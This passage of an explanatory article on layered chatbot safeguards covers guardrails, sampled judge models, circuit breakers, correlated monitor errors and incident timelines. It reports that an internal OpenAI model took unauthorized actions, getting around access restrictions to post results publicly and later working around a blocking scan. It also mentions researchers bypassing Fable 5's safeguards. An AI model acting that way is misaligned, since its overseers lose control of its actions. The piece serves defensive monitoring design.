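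Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try them out, and released them to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change.

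Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Any operator who wants people to check a judge's flags needs to decide in advance which transcripts those people may read.

A sampled judge might not have been much faster. Suppose 0.8% of the shop's replies suddenly became bad, in addition to the usual 0.05%. The judge's flag rate would rise from 2.03% to about 2.58%. With a 5% sample, the shop would need about 30 hours of traffic for the rise to reach three standard deviations. This assumes every affected reply is bad, which was probably not true of the misrouted requests.

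Simpler checks could have found two of the faults. Counting the short requests that reached servers meant for long ones would have shown the misrouting without judging quality. A fixed rule could detect Thai characters in a reply to an English question, and Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. The third fault was much harder to find, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden the error until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

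### Claude Code in spring 2026

After these faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. About six months later, Claude Code users again noticed a decline in quality that the company's evaluations did not reproduce at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the tool. The API was unaffected, so an evaluation that sent questions directly to the model through the API would not have detected the problem.

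On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much less delay, which the company considered a good trade. It had misjudged how much users would mind the lower quality, and after they objected, it restored the old default on April 7.

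On March 26, a second change introduced a bug. The tool was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it deleted that reasoning again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

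Anthropic made the last change on April 16, instructing Claude to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between tool calls. The change had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. The company reversed the change on April 20. Running that evaluation before release could have caught the fault.

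Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code and plans to release risky changes gradually. The shop could similarly send test questions through the same website, instructions and returns tool that customers use.

### Two stops for a whole model

On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using it, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic, the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An operator can limit a suspension to one group of users only if it can identify who belongs to that group.

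The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's guardrails had therefore missed the kind of requests they should have blocked. The company disputes how serious this was, saying that the requests were of a probably harmless kind that it blocks as a precaution, and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports Anthropic's broader objection that if every narrow bypass could take a model offline, no advanced model might be safe enough to launch.

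The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Access returned first on Anthropic's own services, with cloud providers to follow. Anthropic says the classifier it added for the restart blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The second stop happened inside OpenAI, before the model reached the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods without help. During limited internal use, the model began to take actions that nobody had authorized. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website.

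OpenAI's existing evaluations had not shown this behavior. Its controls mostly examined one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that a person would have refused. The company paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions over longer periods.

OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This works much like a judge model with a circuit breaker for a single session.

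Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. That seems generous for at least one of them, a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. In its post of July 20, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. It says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

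### Who noticed

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | A customer | Until the airline refused his refund | Lost the customer's lawsuit |
| DPD, 2024 | A customer | About a day after the update | Switched off the AI element |
| Cursor, 2025 | Customers | Three hours from the Reddit thread to the correction | Corrected the reply and labelled AI emails |
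| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users and staff | Three to four days from release to the first change | Changed the instructions, then restored the previous version |
| Grok, 2025 | Users and staff | 16 hours | Disabled the chatbot and removed old code |
| Claude's servers, 2025 | Users | 8 to 30 days from each fault to the first fix | Reversed two changes and corrected the routing |
| Olive, 2026 | Customers | Less than three weeks from the first dated report | Removed the script |
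| Claude Code, 2026 | Users | 4 to 34 days | Reversed two changes and fixed one error |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Researchers at another company | Three days from launch | Suspended the model on government orders |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Staff monitoring internal use | Dates not published | Paused access and added a monitor |

No company says that a guardrail or judge model alerted it to the fault. OpenAI's internal case is the least clear, because the company doesn't say how much of its monitoring was automatic. An automatic scan did block one of the model's actions, but the model then found a way around it. The press publicized several of these faults after users or staff had noticed them.

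The table makes automatic checks look worse than they are, because the faults they catch rarely become public. The guardrail in the worked example blocks 450 bad drafts a day, or about 164,000 a year, and no customer sees any of them. Companies usually publish detailed accounts when users have already noticed a fault and want an explanation, so these accounts will nearly always show that users noticed it first. Engineering posts do sometimes describe faults that automatic checks caught, such as the jump in replies mentioning tool names that DoorDash found through its daily judge scores.

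The table also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which the automatic checks missed as well. The published cases are therefore not enough to estimate what share of faults these checks catch, or even to set a reliable lower limit. To measure that share, an operator would have to log every fault and how it was first noticed, and have people read a random sample of ordinary conversations for faults that no alarm had reported.

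## How the three layers work together

A guardrail, a judge model and a circuit breaker protect a chatbot better together than any one does alone. How much better depends on whether they miss the same bad replies and whether each one's results reach the part of the system that has to act on them.

### Two checks before delivery

Suppose the shop adds a second check after its guardrail. The guardrail misses 10% of bad drafts, and the second check would miss 30% of them on its own. A bad draft reaches a customer only if it gets past both:

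**joint miss rate = first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on what the first let through**

A guardrail that misses 10% of 500 bad drafts a day lets 50 through. If a second check misses 30% of all bad drafts and its errors are independent of the guardrail's, customers receive 15 of those 50, a joint miss rate of 3%. But the drafts that get past the guardrail may be unusually hard to recognize. If the second check misses 80% of them, customers receive 40, a joint miss rate of 8%. The second check then prevents 10 bad replies a day instead of 35, even though it still misses 30% of all bad drafts.

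Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an equivalent formula for two checks that read the same text. Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the two miss rates and *c* is the correlation between the misses:

**joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + c × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))**

If the first check misses 10% of problems and the second misses 30%, both miss the same 3% when their misses are uncorrelated, and 8% when the correlation is 0.36. At a correlation of about 0.51, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

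### How far the errors of different models coincide

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks missed the same dangerous action, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
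|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One judge missed about half of what the other missed, whereas the patterns missed only about 12% of what the judge missed. Combining judges from different companies hardly helped. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about as much as the misses of Anthropic's models overlapped with each other.

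Yang does not claim that the patterns and judges err independently, because there were too few data to establish it. On another team's collection of risky programs, every check missed most cases, and the patterns and judges missed some of the same ones. The patterns also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field their developers had not written them for, compared with about 6% elsewhere, so they would be of little use in that field even if their errors were independent of the judges'.

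Studies of judge panels also find that models share many errors. They often express the result as a number of independent votes, using the average correlation *c* between the errors of *n* judges:

**independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)**

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people also disagree about many of these sentences.

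On other tasks, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels, estimates that 21 judge configurations are equivalent to about 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped somewhat. The average over all pairs was 0.36, the value that gives the shop's two checks a joint miss rate of 8%, so 8% is a more realistic guess for two language models than 3%.

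Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was also less accurate than the best single model.

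The shop will therefore gain more from a check that works differently than from another model reading the same draft. A program could look up the purchase date in the order system and block any return label for an order older than 30 days. Companies that run their own models could also use an activation probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were less alike than those of two classifiers. But using different methods doesn't help if both checks rely on the same outdated help article.

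### False blocks and the 59% claim

Each added check can also block good drafts. If any one check can block, a good draft reaches the customer only when all of them pass it. For *k* independent checks with the same false-block rate *f*:

**joint false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

Five checks that each block 10% of good traffic together block 41% of it if their errors are independent. Five independent checks with the 0.5% rate of the shop's guardrail would block about 2,460 good drafts a day, instead of the 498 that one blocks. The total is lower when the checks tend to block the same good drafts. If the five 10% checks always blocked the same ones, their combined rate would stay at 10%.

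A real combination can also do worse than the formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven defenses around one model and estimated from each defense's separate results that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some of these defenses change the prompt that later ones receive.

A bad draft is stopped if at least one guardrail judges it correctly. tianpan.co's *LLM Guardrails in Production* gives a common warning that five guardrails, each 90% accurate, leave a system that is only 59% accurate. That figure is the chance that all five judge a message correctly, if their errors are independent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

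Accuracy also counts misses and false blocks together. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad examples, each of the guardrails below is 90% accurate.

| Each guardrail | Bad drafts missed by all five | Good drafts blocked by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, blocks no good drafts | 0.03% | 0% |
| Misses 10%, blocks 10% of good drafts | 0.001% | 41% |
| Misses none, blocks 20% of good drafts | 0% | 67% |

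The 59% figure is correct only as the share of good drafts that reach the customer (the middle row), and only if the guardrails' errors are independent. The warning is still useful because false blocks add up. To estimate their own total, operators need to know each guardrail's false-block rate and how often the guardrails block the same good drafts.

### The worked example, complete

The table's figures are based on the following assumptions. The guardrail reads 1,500 tokens per draft at $0.20 per million tokens and takes 0.1 seconds to check the finished reply. The circuit breaker trips when people confirm four of the judge's flags within six hours. The fault in the last row makes 2% of delivered replies bad and would last a day if nothing stopped it.

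| Layer | Faults it addresses | Bad replies prevented or noticed | Good replies lost | Added delay | Cost per day | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on every draft | Errors visible in a single draft | 450 of 500 prevented a day | About 498 a day | 0.1 s for the whole reply, 3.1 s for the first words | $30 for compute | Before delivery |
| Judge on 5% of replies | Recurring errors, and errors that show across messages | 1.75 of 50 noticed a day | None, but about 99 false flags | None | $22 for compute, $101 for checking flags | Minutes to a day after delivery |
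| Circuit breaker | Sudden faults that affect many replies | About 1,870 of 1,980 prevented during the fault | 49 for each bad reply withheld | None while closed | Almost nothing beyond the judge's costs | About 85 minutes, plus checking |

On a normal day, about 48 bad replies reach customers undetected by any layer. False alarms from the breaker slightly increase the number of good replies lost. If the breaker trips by mistake once every two months and stops the service for an hour each time, the shop loses an average of about 70 good replies a day.

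Now suppose the provider updates the guardrail's model and its miss rate doubles to 20%. Customers receive 100 bad replies a day instead of 50, but the signals hardly change:

- **Guardrail blocks** fall from 948 to 898 a day, when chance alone typically moves the count by about 30. An operator who notices the drop may even take it as good news.
- **Judge flags** rise from about 101 to about 103 a day, with typical chance variation of about 10.
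- **Confirmed flags** double, but only from 1.75 to 3.5 a day. The breaker would trip after roughly a week on average, when customers have received about 350 more bad replies than usual.

The shop can detect this change within minutes by sending 100 known bad drafts through the guardrail after every update. Misses would rise from about 10 to about 20, an increase of more than three standard deviations. This test detects only changes in the guardrail, because old test drafts don't contain new kinds of error from the main model.

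Some updates are unannounced. Yang asked for one Claude model and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was the field that records which model answered. A shop that logs this field on every call can rerun its test drafts whenever the value changes.

### Broken links between the layers

A layer can also work correctly and still have no effect, as at Lumivate, where the release gate ignored the judge's notes. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 such faults in 11 projects for building or protecting LLM applications. In NVIDIA's guardrail library, a pattern detector correctly reported a match, but the software never passed it to the code that blocks replies, so the text went out. In other cases, new kinds of input bypassed a check. For example, if the shop let customers upload photos, a guardrail that reads only text could run normally without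 examining them. Liao chose repaired faults that could be reproduced reliably, so the count doesn't show how common such faults are.

A layer can also be connected to the others and still have almost no effect on the outcome. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined their own research group's security gateway, which sends uncertain inputs to a classifier. The rest of the gateway blocked most of these inputs whatever the classifier decided. The classifier could change at most 152 of 25,000 decisions, all of them on attacks, and only by letting the attack through. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier therefore made almost no difference.

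Some checks return "review" instead of "allow" or "block", which helps only if someone reviews those cases. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if "review" counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't.

The judge's verdicts are cheap labels for training the guardrail, but training on them can let more bad drafts through and hide them from the dashboard. If the guardrail learns to copy the judge exactly, it blocks the 70% of bad drafts that the judge would flag and delivers the other 150 a day, three times as many as before. The judge flags none of these, so the dashboard shows no errors, and the shop may be pleased with how closely the two agree. The guardrail also blocks almost 2,000 good drafts a day that the judge would wrongly flag. To avoid these problems, the shop needs labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

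The block rate alone does not show how many bad replies reach customers. The drop from 948 to 898 blocks could also mean that the main model had improved and produced 444 bad drafts a day instead of 500. Customers would then receive 44 bad replies a day, not the 100 in the case above, although the number of blocks would be the same. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a labelled sample of delivered replies or a test of the guardrail on known bad drafts.

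Finally, a faulty judge can trip the breaker when nothing is wrong with the chatbot. In two of Yang's data collections, a judge recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one and 76 of 379 in the other. The collections differed in the instructions, the number of cases per call and the way the software delivered them. If the shop's judge began to flag 20% of good replies, a breaker based on the cumulative total of unchecked flags would trip in about 20 minutes.

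*Agent Capsules* (2026) describes a controller that averages the judge's last ten scores before reverting a change. Averaging protects against one odd score but not against a judge that has become stricter. The agent software in *Springdrift* (2026) treats an error in its safety probe as inconclusive and warns the operator after three errors in a row. The shop could do the same when its judge fails to answer. It would still need hand-checked flags or a fixed set of labelled replies to notice that the judge has become too strict.

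### Testing the whole chain with known faults

Operators can find broken connections between layers by introducing a known fault and tracing it through the system. Liao calls this test a canary contract. It places a harmless marker, such as a forbidden word, only in the part of the system that has changed, then checks separately whether the monitor detected the marker and whether the system acted on it. In the NVIDIA case, the system did not act on what the detector found.

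The shop can use the 60-day promise as its marker and send it from a test account that can't trigger real refunds.

| Link | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail to delivery | Replace a draft with one that promises 60 days | The test account gets the fallback |
| Delivery to judge | Send the same reply with the guardrail off for this account, and force it into the sample | The judge flags the reply |
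| Judge to breaker | Have a person confirm the flag | The breaker's count rises by one |
| Breaker to service | Repeat until the count reaches the limit, on a copy of the service | The fallback replaces normal replies, and staff get an alert |

If the judge flags the reply and someone confirms it but the count doesn't rise, the fault is between the judge and the breaker. The marker has to be an obvious error, because a guardrail that misses 10% of bad drafts may let a subtle one through even when every link works. To measure the miss rate, the shop needs a larger and more varied test set. It also has to keep test replies out of the live counts, or they could trip the breaker.

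*From Logs to Faults* (2026) presents a tool that automates part of this for chatbots that retrieve documents. The developer chooses a stage, a type of fault and the number of questions to affect. The tool then inserts the fault into a running system, so that later stages respond to the altered output. It also reports how often its own checker identifies the affected stage.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend another test, replacing a check's verdicts with a constant. If the shop makes its guardrail return "block" for every test draft in one run and "pass" in the next, and the same replies go out both times, the verdicts aren't reaching the code that delivers replies. Switching the check off is less informative, because the result depends on what the system does with unchecked messages. In their gateway, switching off the classifier changed from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on how they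 did it.

### Where to spend more money

Suppose the shop can spend another $450 a day. At the prices assumed earlier, that would pay for any one of three improvements:

- **A stronger guardrail.** The judge model also checks every draft that passes the guardrail, before delivery. It misses between 30% and 80% of the remaining bad drafts, depending on how far its errors coincide with the guardrail's.
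- **A larger judged sample.** The judge scores 23% of replies instead of 5%, and people check all the flags.
- **A faster stop.** The judge scores every reply, and the breaker uses the number of flags without waiting for people to check them.

| Fault | Stronger guardrail | Larger judged sample | Faster stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and grave: one reply reveals a customer's address | 20–70% chance of preventing it | 16% chance of noticing it afterwards, up from 3.5% | One more flag, too few to trip the breaker |
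| Frequent and minor: 50 bad replies a day | 10–35 prevented a day, but about 1,980 good replies blocked | About 8 noticed a day, up from 2 | No effect, because the normal count includes them |
| Sudden: an update causes 82 bad replies an hour | 16–57 prevented an hour | Stops after about 30 bad replies, plus those sent during checking | Stops after about 40 bad replies |

Only the stronger guardrail acts in time to stop rare, serious faults. The shop should apply it only where such faults can occur, because it blocks 2% of good replies and adds about a second to each answer. If it is applied to 10% of traffic, it costs about $45 and blocks about 200 good replies a day. In the address case, a better fix is to let the chatbot retrieve only the logged-in customer's records.

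Before adding a second check, the shop should test it on bad replies that got past the first. Yang added patterns for cloud software to the text-pattern check, which cut its miss rate by a fifth. But the new patterns added nothing when the check was combined with any three of the judges, because those judges already caught everything the patterns did. The test replies should be ones that customers or human reviewers identified as bad. If the shop used replies that its judge had flagged, the same model would catch nearly all of them when tested as the second check.

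The larger sample is the best of the three for frequent, minor faults, but it may not be necessary. The existing 5% sample already gives the shop about 52 confirmed bad replies a month, enough to find the most common causes. Spending money on correcting help articles and instructions would probably prevent more bad replies than spending it on finding more examples of the same errors.

For sudden regressions, the larger sample does slightly better in the table than the faster automatic stop, assuming someone checks each flag within minutes, day and night. At $30 an hour, keeping one person on duty around the clock costs $720 a day, more than the whole budget. The automatic stop needs nobody on duty, though someone still has to find the cause before the service restarts.

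*ParetoBandit* (2026) simulates a milder response, in which software that distributes requests among several models sends fewer to one that gets worse. When one model's quality fell by about 18% while it kept answering at the usual price, the software reduced its share of requests from 71% to 50%, using only the quality scores. This limits the damage from a moderate decline, but half of the requests still go to the faulty model, so a full switch is safer for a serious fault.

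Many sudden faults follow an update, so the shop could judge every reply for the first 24 hours after each one and then return to 5%. With two updates a month, this faster stop would cost about $850 a month instead of $13,500 ($450 a day). Outside those hours, the shop would detect a sudden fault, such as a wrongly edited help article, only as fast as it does now.
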